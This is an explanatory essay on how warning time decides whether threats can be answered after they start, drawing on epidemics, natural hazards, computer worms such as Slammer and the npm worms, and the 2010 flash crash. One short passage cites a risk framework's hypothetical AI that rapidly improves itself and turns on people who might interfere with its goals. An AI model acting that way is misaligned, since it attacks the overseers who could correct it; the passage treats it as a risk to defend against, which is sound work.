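# Warning time and speed of harm: which threats can be answered after they start and which must be prevented

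## How warning time separates threats that can be answered from threats that must be prevented

Warning time is how long people have to act after someone recognises a danger and before its damage becomes unacceptable. Weather forecasters, epidemiologists, security engineers and researchers on catastrophic risk all use some version of the idea, because warning time determines which kind of protection is worth paying for. A house fire usually starts small and takes minutes to fill a building, so towns keep fire brigades. A gas explosion does its damage in less than a second, so protection against it depends on valves, pipes and building codes, and the fire brigade deals with the aftermath.

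Four durations sort threats in this way. The *window* runs from the start of a harmful process until its damage passes a stated limit. The *detection lag* runs from the same start until someone recognises the process as a threat. Warning time is the window minus the detection lag. *Response time* runs from recognition until a countermeasure takes effect, which can be long after somebody orders it. The test is then a single comparison:

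response time < window − detection lag

A threat is *respondable* if some achievable response time satisfies this condition. If none does, the threat is *prevent-only*, meaning people must either stop it from starting or have working protection in place before it does.

Security engineers use a similar rule. Winn Schwartau, who writes on computer security, states it as P > D + R, meaning that a barrier must hold for longer (P) than defenders need to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R). His example is a jewellery shop. The alarm registers a break-in within about a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive, so if the window glass gives no protection, they have 121 seconds to rob the shop. Glass that held for three minutes would keep them out until the police arrived.

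Whether a threat can be answered after it starts or must be prevented depends on the limit chosen for acceptable harm. The same epidemic might be answerable if the limit is the number of intensive-care beds, but have to be prevented if the limit is the first death.

### Counting in doublings

Many harms grow by copying, as when each infected person or machine infects others. While nothing checks it, such a harm doubles at a steady interval, its *doubling time* T. If it starts at size H₀, its size after time t is

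H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Set H(t) equal to the limit L, take logarithms to base 2, and solve for t:

window = T × log2(L / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting harm and the limit. From one case to a million there are 19.9 of them. COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled about every three days before social distancing slowed them, according to Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, and at that pace the millionth case is 60 days away. The Slammer computer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured. At that pace the same growth takes two minutes and 49 seconds. (The real worm ran short of bandwidth and of vulnerable machines long before it reached a million.)

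If people recognise the process only when it has grown to size S, they have used up T × log2(S / H₀) of the window, and the warning time is T × log2(L / S). The warning time therefore doesn't depend on the starting size, only on T and how far below the limit the harm still is when somebody notices.

| Growth | Doublings | At 3 days each | At 8.5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 case to 1,000, where someone notices (detection lag) | 10.0 | 30 days | 85 seconds |
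| From 1,000 cases to 1,000,000 (warning time) | 10.0 | 30 days | 85 seconds |
| Extra time if the limit is ten times higher | 3.3 | 10 days | 28 seconds |

Raising the limit therefore gains little time. Pellis and colleagues point out that doubling local hospital capacity, which takes an immense effort, delays the day when demand exceeds it by only three days. Recognising the outbreak when it is half the size gives the same delay.

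The formula also gives the latest moment to act. A response that takes time R must begin while the harm is still below L / 2^(R/T). For COVID-19, Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of distancing typically became visible about nine days after it began. Cases were doubling every three days, so a government had to act by the time they reached an eighth of the number it could tolerate. In Britain, daily confirmed cases kept rising for nine days after the advice of 13 March 2020 that people with symptoms should isolate themselves, and grew roughly eightfold. Much of this delay was a lag in detection. Britain was mostly testing people who reached hospital, and incubation plus the time from first symptoms to admission averaged nine days or more, so each day's count reflected infections from more than a week earlier.

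When the same expression is applied to the Slammer worm's doubling time, no starting size is small enough to allow an hour for a response. Many network operators were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, which is fast for people, but an hour is more than 420 times the worm's doubling time.

Epidemiologists more often describe an outbreak by its basic reproduction number, R₀, than by its doubling time. R₀ is the average number of people one case infects in a susceptible population. Pellis and colleagues argue that it is the wrong quantity for timing. It indicates how much transmission a government must stop, but not how soon. Estimates of R₀ for COVID-19 also ranged from 1.4 to 6.49, partly because they depend on assumptions about spread before symptoms. Anyone can read the doubling time off the case counts, and it stays the same if health services miss a constant share of cases.

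The formula assumes steady doubling, but an outbreak slows as it runs out of people to infect, which lengthens the window. The formula therefore tends to underestimate the window for harms that spread by copying. It is not useful for harms that arrive in one or two jumps.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a framework that also covers the jumps. It describes three layers of defence that a threat must get through to cause extinction. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe that has started grows to a global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, for instance because isolated communities or people with stored food survive and rebuild. The response layer also includes preparations made before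 a catastrophe to reduce its damage.

They then sort threats by how the damage grows, counting from the moment when people could first react. With *large* risks, the damage is already enormous at that moment. Their standard case is an asteroid strike, where nobody can intervene between the impact and the worldwide effects. In the formula, the harm at recognition is at or above the limit and the warning time is zero. Spotting the asteroid years ahead helps a great deal, but they count that as prevention and advance mitigation because no damage has yet occurred. Someone who measured warning time from when the asteroid entered its collision course would class the same threat as one that can be answered. Both approaches lead to the same actions (building telescopes and deflectors), but comparisons between threats go wrong if warning time is measured from different starting points.

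*Leverage* risks start small and become huge in very few steps. Nuclear war is an example, since a handful of people can start it through a chain of command designed to concentrate power. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step prevents most of the damage, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a response is worth preparing if it can act exactly at the leverage point.

*Cascading* risks grow through many moderate steps, as epidemics do. They usually leave the most room for response, and earlier responses work better. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name some properties that can make a response harder or impossible. A cascade may make cooperation harder by cutting communications or destroying trust. It may also not look like a threat. For example, a pathogen with a long incubation period travels further before anyone sees the hazard. Or a cascade may happen so fast that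 it is over before any response begins. The researchers expect automation to create more systems without humans in the loop, and perhaps more opportunities for new kinds of cascade.

They consider a hypothetical AI system that rapidly improves itself and turns on people who might interfere with its goals. If one discrete algorithmic advance sets this off, they class it as leverage; otherwise it could be a very fast cascade. The difference matters in practice because a single decisive step at least gives people a specific point to guard.

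Responding after a threat starts can fail because the threat arrives at full size, grows too fast for any response, or stays hidden until almost no time is left to act. Each problem needs a different remedy. Better surveillance does nothing about an asteroid that has already hit and very little about a harm that doubles every few seconds, but it could be most of what is needed against a pandemic that spreads unnoticed.

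Irreversibility makes each of these failures more likely because it lowers the limit. The limit can sit at the point where repair becomes too expensive if people can repair the damage, but otherwise it has to sit near the first loss that matters. Lowering the limit a thousandfold removes ten doublings from the window, which is a month for a disease that doubles every three days. The irreversible loss may also come well before the one that makes the news. Staupe-Delgado and Rubin (2022), in *Challenges Associated with Creeping Disasters in Disaster Risk Science and Practice*, describe families in a famine who go hungry rather than slaughter their livestock, because eating the animals would get them through the season but leave them vulnerable for years. A relief agency that sets its limit at deaths will overestimate how much time those families have.

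### Where to spend

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn the three layers into a product. The probability p that a given threat causes extinction within some period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Halving any one of the factors halves p. Suppose c is 0.1, g is 0.96 and e is 0.05, which makes p 0.0048. Bringing c down to 0.05 gives 0.0024, and so does bringing g down to 0.48. The first change removes only five percentage points and the second removes 48, yet they are worth the same. Their advice is therefore to ask which factor a given budget can halve most often.

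That is why they recommend against spending on response when g is close to 1. A probability that high is often very hard to reduce to a half. Almost any large asteroid strike that causes a catastrophe will cause a global one, and it is unclear what anyone could do at that stage, so the money should go to deflection beforehand and secure food supplies for afterwards. If every layer has a fair chance of stopping the threat and the budget is big enough, diminishing returns favour spending on all three.

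The advice needs qualifying because g, roughly the probability that response takes longer than the warning allows, can be near 1 for two different reasons. It may be physically impossible to respond in time, as with the asteroid. Or nobody may have built a response yet, in which case the first money spent could halve g cheaply, and the same rule would favour response. An estimate of g based on present-day capacity does not show which reason applies. The framework also leaves out interactions between layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment.

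### Three kinds of countermeasure

The time available to respond to a threat depends heavily on the kind of response. *Case-by-case isolation* means finding and cutting off each infected person, machine or account separately. It disturbs few bystanders, but the work grows with the number of infections. Suppose health workers can isolate k cases a day. An outbreak of N cases with doubling time T adds about 0.69 × N / T new cases daily, so isolation reduces the number of cases only while N is below about 1.44 × k × T. With a three-day doubling time and capacity for 100 isolations a day, that ceiling is about 430 active cases, even if every isolation is immediate and perfect. Above it, cases grow faster than workers can isolate them, so workers must contain the outbreak before it reaches the ceiling, even if hospitals are far from full.

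A *system-wide fix* is a single measure that stops all further spread once it is in force, such as a traffic filter or a trading halt. It takes about as long to impose on a million cases as on a hundred, but it burdens everyone, including people the harm would never have reached. Slammer was easy to filter without much disruption because it used a network port that carried little essential traffic. Moore and colleagues later warned in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) that filtering a port used for ordinary web traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Site operators applied the Slammer filters independently, which was in effect a *decentralised response*, meaning action by many independent actors, none of whom can command the others. Other system-wide fixes may need someone with the authority to order them.

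*Defence in place*, such as patched software or clean indoor air, works even if nobody has recognised the attack. Detection lag and response time therefore do not count in the test, and this is the only one of the three that helps against a prevent-only threat already under way. But somebody must pay for it in advance, against attacks that may never come, and it protects only those who have it. Before the flaw that Slammer exploited became public, Microsoft had released a patch for it, but the worm still infected at least 75,000 machines.

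### Long warnings and late action

Natural hazards offer the longest record of warning times, and they show how loosely a long warning is tied to a good response.

People have only minutes to respond to a tornado warning. The US National Weather Service aims for an average of at least 13 minutes between a warning and the tornado's arrival at each point on its track. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that the service had not met this goal since the 2011 fiscal year. Over the same period, it met its goal for false alarms in nine years out of twelve, though that goal allows up to 71% of warnings to be false. The two results are probably connected. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, which included the one that struck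 Joplin, Missouri, false alarms fell slightly while detection and lead times got worse. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which would reduce false alarms but also shorten warning times.

An average lead time also hides differences in how much warning people get. On 13 December 2022, a tornado in the area of the Dallas–Fort Worth forecast office stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after it touched down, so people at the start of its path had none. The official lead time for the event is 2.65 minutes, because the National Weather Service averages lead time over every minute of the track.

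Even a perfect tornado warning would not prevent most of the economic loss. In its reply to the evaluation, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather service's parent agency, argued that nearly all property loss from tornadoes is damage to buildings, and that little can be done to reduce it in the time a forecast gives. People can reach a shelter in 13 minutes, so the threat to life can often be answered after a warning, but damage to houses has to be prevented beforehand through stronger construction.

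Hurricane warning times are measured in days. A hurricane watch from NOAA means that hurricane conditions are possible, with tropical-storm-force winds beginning within 48 hours, about 220 times the tornado goal. That figure applies only to storms that behave as forecast. Cyclone Rai, which struck the Philippines in late 2021, intensified rapidly and unexpectedly in the hours before landfall, too late for many preparations to begin. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* uses the case to illustrate that a warning system is a chain running from observation through forecasting and communication to a decision, and that the weakest link largely determines what the whole chain achieves.

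Drought and famine have not been the easiest threats to answer, even though they unfold over months or years. UNISDR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, found that earthquakes, the fastest-onset hazard, and drought, the slowest, were the hardest to predict and posed the greatest challenges for early warning. Slow hazards have no obvious beginning. Staupe-Delgado and Rubin point out that famine (which war and destitution now cause more often than drought does) is hard to tell apart from chronic hunger until it is far advanced.

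The response to the 2011 famine in Somalia came late despite early warnings, and about a quarter of a million people died. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US aid agency, and a partner unit run by the UN's food agency issued warnings throughout the 11 months before the UN declared a famine in July, including a specific warning of famine in March. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes these warnings as notable for their timeliness and quality, and blames the late response on a lack of incentives for early action.

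Staupe-Delgado and Rubin are more critical of the information available about Somalia. Aid organisations had placed key staff in Nairobi for security reasons, had trouble distinguishing this crisis from Somalia's regular food shortages, and did not properly seek reliable data on the ground. Poor information may well have delayed the response. But South Sudan in 2017 helps somewhat in deciding between the two explanations, because they report that the main humanitarian organisations were slow to mobilise there even though the warnings were timely.

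They attribute the pattern they call "early warning, late response" partly to politics and partly to rules. A government that acts early pays now to prevent a disaster that voters will never see, and a problem that changes little from day to day is seldom a top priority. The UN's criteria for famine include more than 30% of children acutely malnourished and more than two deaths per 10,000 people per day, so a declaration confirms harm that has already happened. Several countries and international organisations cannot legally release response funds until someone declares an emergency. Under such rules, the detection lag takes up most of the time available to respond, however early the forecast was.

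Passing the test shows only that a response could arrive in time. Response time should include the weeks spent arguing, finding money and waiting for a formal declaration, which in slow disasters can take longer than the physical work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend maintaining standing response capacity and having contingency plans ready to execute, which removes some of that delay in advance. They add that the plans must remain usable during the event, so instructions for a power cut should not exist only on computers.

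None of these classifications is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that what counts as fast depends on the speed of the response, and technical progress can produce quicker threats as well as quicker responses. Tornado forecasting is improving. According to the NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026), its Warn-on-Forecast system has shown it can give lead times of up to two hours, and it moved to the National Weather Service as a demonstration in 2025. A hospital ward or school that could not be evacuated in 13 minutes could be evacuated in two hours, though the longer warning would not protect the buildings. For threats that leave only a few minutes, too little time for any person to respond, Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that detection and response would both have to be automatic.

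## Computer worms from Code Red to the present

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Researchers measured two worms of the early 2000s, Code Red and Slammer, closely enough to work out how fast a response would have had to be. Since September 2025, worms have also spread through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download ready-made code. The company that runs npm can act across the whole registry, which nobody could do across the internet of 2003.

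### Code Red

Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July, but a mistake in its design kept it from spreading far. eEye's staff received logs of its attacks on 13 July and worked through the night to analyse the worm.

The version of Code Red that did the damage began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy monitored a large block of unused internet addresses, where an incoming connection is nearly always suspect, and counted 359,104 machines infected in under 14 hours (*Code-Red*, 2002). At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to.

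When Code Red began to spread, people had known about the flaw it used for a month and about a nearly identical worm for a week, so the detection lag was close to zero. The response was much slower. *Internet Quarantine* (2003), by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that most owners took 16 days to remove the flaw and that thousands had still not done so after six weeks. Moore and colleagues later put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, so 16 days is more than 600 doubling times. Some owners who acted on the day were still too late, because the worm reached their machines while they were installing the patch.

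The worm's code would make it start spreading again on 1 August, and national news programmes said so. Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day from 24 July to 28 August. Up to the end of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. The worm returned on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. The patched share rose quickly only after that, from 32% to 64%. As in the famines, visible damage did more to make people act than an accurate and well-publicised forecast did.

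Many owners probably didn't know that the warning applied to them. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, which suggests office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66% of the infected machines in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication with non-English-speaking countries. The speed of the overall response depended on a great many inattentive owners, each of whom had to hear about the patch, understand it and install it.

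### Slammer

Slammer's victims had even longer to prepare. Microsoft heard about the flaw on 31 May 2002, according to the records of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. The company's bulletin announcing the patch is dated 24 July (*Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, forwarded to a security mailing list by Ahmad, 2002). The worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, 185 days after the date of the bulletin.

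The Slammer worm left almost no time to respond once it started. Its doubling time of 8.5 seconds made it about 260 times as fast as Code Red. Moore and colleagues found that it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Network operators put filters in place within the hour, but this was too late to protect those machines, and Moore and colleagues write that the filters did nothing to limit the spread. The filters did relieve the congestion. Slammer carried no instructions to destroy anything, and most of its harm came from the volume of traffic it sent. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. If the aim is to limit the number of infected machines, Slammer had to be prevented, but people could still reduce the hours of disruption after it started. Had the worm been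 written to wipe disks, filters that arrived an hour later would have done little for the machines it had already reached.

Faster worms also put less popular software at risk. A worm that searches at random has trouble finding rare targets, so attackers had paid little attention to programs running on 20,000 machines or fewer. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

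### How fast a response has to be

*Internet Quarantine* takes the question of timing further with a model borrowed from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which one infected machine finds new victims early in the outbreak. The factor (1 − i) slows growth as more of the machines the worm finds are already infected.

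For a worm that tries addresses at random, β follows from three numbers. Suppose each infected machine sends r probes a second, N machines are vulnerable, and there are 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. Each probe then has a chance of N/2³² of finding a vulnerable machine, so β = rN/2³². Moore and colleagues used 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines for Code Red:

β = 10 × 360,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00084 per second

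1/β ≈ 1,190 seconds ≈ 20 minutes

An infected machine therefore needs about 20 minutes, on average, to infect another one.

Isolating infected machines one by one can stop a worm only if defenders block each machine within a time 1/β of its infection, where β is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time. If defenders take a time R to block each machine, it infects βR others on average before it is blocked. When βR is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. This is the same condition as a basic reproduction number below 1 in an epidemic.

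The simulations are consistent with this. They assumed that news of each infected machine reached every other machine at once, and they counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. Blocking infected machines one by one met this standard if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Between 20 and 30 minutes, the number of infections rose steeply, and at two hours or more the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. Given unlimited time, the worm would infect them all at any reaction time above 20 minutes.

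In the simulations, a filter that blocked the worm's content had to be in force within two hours. One description of the worm is enough to block every copy, so the outbreak grows unchecked until the filter is in force and then stops. Starting from a single machine, the model takes 8.2/β, about 2.7 hours, to reach 1% of 360,000 machines. The simulations gave a shorter deadline partly because some worms happen to find several victims early, and Moore and colleagues wanted a defence that would work in 95 outbreaks out of 100. After four hours without any defence, the average simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines, but to cover 95 outbreaks in 100 they had to allow for 80%.

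Both deadlines shrink in step with the worm's speed.

| Probes per second | 1/β | Deadline for blocking machines one by one | Deadline for filtering content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 seconds | about 12 seconds, from 1/β | 2 minutes |

The simulated deadlines in the first row keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines, and those in the lower rows to 10%.

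The real Code Red spread more slowly than the simulated one, whose β implies a doubling time of 14 minutes. Moore and colleagues reported 37 minutes, and *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) used a contact rate of 0.0005 per second, which corresponds to 23 minutes. Defenders would have had 53 minutes to block each machine on the first estimate and 33 on the second, still far less than the 24 hours that Moore and colleagues thought human administrators needed as a minimum. The advantage of filtering over blocking hardly depends on which estimate is right, because a change in β changes the deadlines for both by the same factor.

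Filtering loses that advantage if every copy of a worm looks different. Defenders then need a new description for each infected machine, and the time they have to respond falls from two hours back towards 20 minutes.

Brumley and colleagues put 1/β for Slammer at about 10 seconds. In their simulations, blocking each machine five seconds after it was infected prevented almost all further infections. With a 30-second delay, the worm kept spreading even when every machine took part in the defense. People can't respond that quickly, but software might. *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching* (Chen and Heidemann, 2004) describes a system for routers that looks for a sudden rise in similar connection attempts both into and out of a network. In simulations of a Slammer outbreak, it detected the worm in about four seconds, and less than 1% of the machines in the protected network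 became infected. When the simulated worm targeted nearby machines more often, about 9% became infected.

Those results leave out the time routers would need to alert one another, which could matter a lot when the deadline is ten seconds. The system would also block legitimate traffic on the same port, at least until someone found a more exact description of the worm. As with tornado warnings, faster detection tends to bring more false alarms.

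### How many networks have to take part

The deadlines in the table assume that everyone on the internet takes part in filtering. Moore and colleagues then tested what happens when only some networks filter. They mapped the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the internet on the day of the Code Red outbreak and placed about 339,000 of the infected machines on the map. They set the reaction time at two hours, which had kept Code Red under 1% when everyone filtered.

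When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by large internet providers worked much better because they carry other people's traffic and can therefore block more of the paths between vulnerable machines. The worm reached only a minority of machines when the 20 largest providers filtered traffic, and less than 5% when the 40 largest did. Three-quarters of the customer networks covered about 75% of the paths, while the ten largest providers alone covered 88% and the 40 largest covered 98%.

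Filtering by the 100 largest providers did not contain faster worms. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, and any worm sending 60 or more reached 10%. Reacting faster made no difference, even when the reaction time was under one second. These providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks (98.9% of the paths between individual machines), but the worm spread along the few that stayed open. When half of the customer networks (more than 5,000) filtered instead, they couldn't keep even Code Red to 10%.

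A threat can require prevention even when the response is practically instant, because the response may not reach everywhere. The general test compares only durations, so it should also require that the countermeasure cover enough of the routes by which the harm spreads. A filter with gaps slows a worm down, but a fast enough worm will still infect a large share of machines before anyone can repair them.

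The results also matter for decentralised response, because 40 companies near the centre of the network achieved more than thousands of willing participants at its edges. Forty companies can agree without anyone having the power to command them, though Moore and colleagues expected even this to take extensive cooperation. Chen and Heidemann were less hopeful, and designed their system for one provider at a time because administrative problems and a lack of mutual trust made it hard for providers to share alerts.

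Whether independent actors join in also depends on how they benefit. Brumley and colleagues compared defences that protect the machine they run on with those that stop an infected machine from attacking others. The second kind, which they call local containment, gives its owner no advantage, because the owner's machine is as likely to catch the worm as anyone else's. It is also useful only if nearly everyone adopts it. Running it on half of all machines slows the worm only by a factor of two, and running it on 90% slows it by a factor of ten. Content filters protect the machines that install them. In a simulated Code Red outbreak where only a quarter of machines took part, the filters prevented new infections on those machines once they were running, while all the other machines eventually caught the worm. Self-interest gives people a reason to adopt this kind of defence, so it is more likely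 to spread without a central authority.

### Combining protection with automatic response

*Internet Quarantine* offers no way to stop the fastest worms. Later researchers replied that a defence installed beforehand can help even if it is imperfect, because it may slow a worm enough for an automatic response to stop it.

*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* (Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, 2004) combined two measures against worms. Each network limited how many outside addresses any of its machines could contact in a given time, and exchanged alerts with a group of other networks. A network began filtering only after receiving enough alerts, so a single false alarm could not trigger it. The connection limit restrains worms that spread too fast for the alerts, while the alerts have time to spread when a worm is slow enough to stay under the limit. In simulations, the combination reduced the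 spread substantially more than either measure alone, but the simulated internet had only 1,000 machines in 100 equal networks.

Brumley and colleagues went after the fastest worms directly. Their protection in place makes each attempt to infect a machine succeed only with a small probability p, for instance because the layout of the machine's memory differs from that of its neighbours. If every vulnerable machine has this protection, the model becomes

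di/dt = pβi(1 − i) until the response takes effect, and 0 afterwards

The protection multiplies the doubling time by 1/p. Brumley and colleagues took p to be 1 in 65,536. The number of machines infected by a worm like Slammer would then double every 6.4 days instead of every 8.5 seconds, giving people enough time to write and test a filter.

Their hardest case was a hypothetical worm that starts with a complete list of vulnerable machines, so it doesn't have to search for them. At Slammer's average rate, each infected machine would attack about 4,000 vulnerable machines a second, and no filter could take effect in time. With the protection in place, only one attempt in 65,536 succeeds, so each infected machine infects another about every 16 seconds, which is close to the original Slammer's pace. If a filter took effect after 30 seconds, the outbreak would have grown to only about six times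 its starting size.

In the simulations, filtering and blocking on their own had little effect on such worms, and protection alone only delayed them. Protection combined with a 30-second filter did best of the combinations the team compared and improved the most as more machines adopted it. Brumley and colleagues concluded that it is possible to defend against even the fastest worms.

That conclusion applies only to machines that have the protection. A worm with a full list of targets would reach the others long before the filter did. Brumley and colleagues also found that a worm that kept retrying the same protected machine soon got through. Having each machine refuse further connections from a source after ten failed attempts restored most of the delay. The 30-second response was an assumption of the simulation. An outbreak this fast also leaves no time to correct a faulty filter.

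### The npm worms of 2025 and 2026

The npm worms depend on people more than Slammer did, because a copy does nothing until somebody installs the package that contains it. The worm then steals the victim's publishing credentials and adds itself to other packages the victim can publish.

Researchers publicly reported the first of them, Shai-Hulud, on 15 September 2025, one day after the first infected package appeared, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Compromises npm Supply Chain*. The campaign affected more than 180 packages. A second wave followed in November. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that this wave was much more automated and was still compromising new code repositories after others had been removed.

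The waves of 2026 were faster. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, timed two of them in May. The August wave, known as ChainDrop, compromised 440 packages in under four hours (CyberScoop, *Massive supply-chain attack compromises 440 packages under four hours*).

| Date | Extent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2026 | 84 malicious releases across 42 packages | 6 minutes |
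| 19 May 2026 | 639 malicious releases across 323 packages | about 1 hour |
| 4 August 2026 | more than 440 packages | under 4 hours |

For August, Microsoft reported more than 400 poisoned packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported about three times as many.

At these speeds, detection within a day is too slow to limit the number of infected packages. Even if npm had removed every malicious release one hour after it appeared, the wave of 19 May would have been nearly complete before the first removal. Quick removal still matters, because harm also depends on how many people install each package while it is available. Keyv, where the August attack began, has more than 600 million downloads a month, or roughly 830,000 an hour. Many of those downloads would have fetched an older, clean version, so the hourly figure is an upper limit on the number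 of people exposed in each hour of delay.

The August worm stopped producing new infected packages after about four hours, according to researchers at the security firm Wiz. That marked the end of the spread, but the clean-up took longer to judge. Unit 42 found 453 public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data, and all of them were gone by the time Unit 42 published its analysis.

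GitHub also runs npm, so it can withdraw an infected release for everyone. No internet provider had comparable reach in 2003. But withdrawing a release doesn't clean the machines that have already installed it or make stolen credentials secret again. Only the victims and the services that issued the credentials can fix these problems, one case at a time. In the May attack, the worm would delete the user's home folder if the stolen GitHub credential stopped working, so victims had to remove the worm before cancelling the credential.

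Removing a worm also does not stop the next outbreak. The worm's source code became public on 12 May 2026, so other attackers could reuse it. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a version researchers had already documented appeared in four new npm releases in September, despite the registry's malware scanning. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary.

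One defence that can be in place before an attack is package aging, in which developers refuse to install any release until it has been public for a set time. Wiz named it as one of the measures that might reduce the eventual damage from the August attack. If developers wait three days, a worm that researchers expose within a day never reaches them. Package aging needs no central authority, and it directly benefits those who adopt it. However, someone must examine new releases during the wait, or the harm will only start later.

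Waiting also delays security patches, which needed to be installed promptly to stop Code Red and Slammer. A week's delay would have added little risk in either case, because owners would still have had 16 days to install the patch before Code Red's main outbreak and 178 days before Slammer. The delay becomes more dangerous if attackers, perhaps with help from AI, learn to exploit a newly published flaw within days.

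## The flash crash of May 2010 and automatic trading halts

Exchanges use the kind of automatic response that worm researchers mostly had to simulate. When a price moves too far too quickly, an exchange's software stops trading, and nobody has to find the cause first. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 tested one such halt. US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes, and most had recovered about half an hour later.

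### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). News about the European debt crisis had already pushed prices down that day, trading was unusually volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, and ignored price and time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from a joint report on the sequence of events, published that September by staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission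 (SEC). Trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level. A program tied to volume sells faster as volume rises, whether or not more people want to keep what it sells.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts but didn't mean to hold them for long. In the version of their study later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. Other traders bought E-minis while selling the matching shares and index funds, which carried the fall into the stock market.

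By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME's parent company, told the Senate banking committee that several traders then sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price dropped 12.75 points, or 1.2%.

At that point CME's software paused trading for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If the next trade would trigger enough of them to move the E-mini more than six points, the software stops matching buyers with sellers, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction, as it does every morning.

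The E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in less than six minutes, nearly three times as fast as before the pause, while the price was rising. The size of the sale can't explain the fall on its own, since the market absorbed even faster selling once buyers had come back.

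Many individual shares and funds reached their most extreme prices after the futures market had started to recover. Falling prices set off stop orders, many from small investors, and some of these orders found almost no buyers. They traded against "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post only to meet a formal duty to quote. Some shares changed hands for a penny. In their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CFTC and SEC staff reported that about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

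### Why nobody could have stepped in

For nearly all of the thirteen minutes, the sale didn't look like a threat. The same company and others had made hedges of similar size before, and it was easy to attribute falling prices to the news from Europe. By the time the fall was plainly abnormal, the E-mini was losing 12.75 points in half a second, fast enough to lose another 5% in about two seconds. No official could have noticed this, consulted the exchange and ordered a halt in time. Twelve days later, the regulators' staff still had only working hypotheses about the cause.

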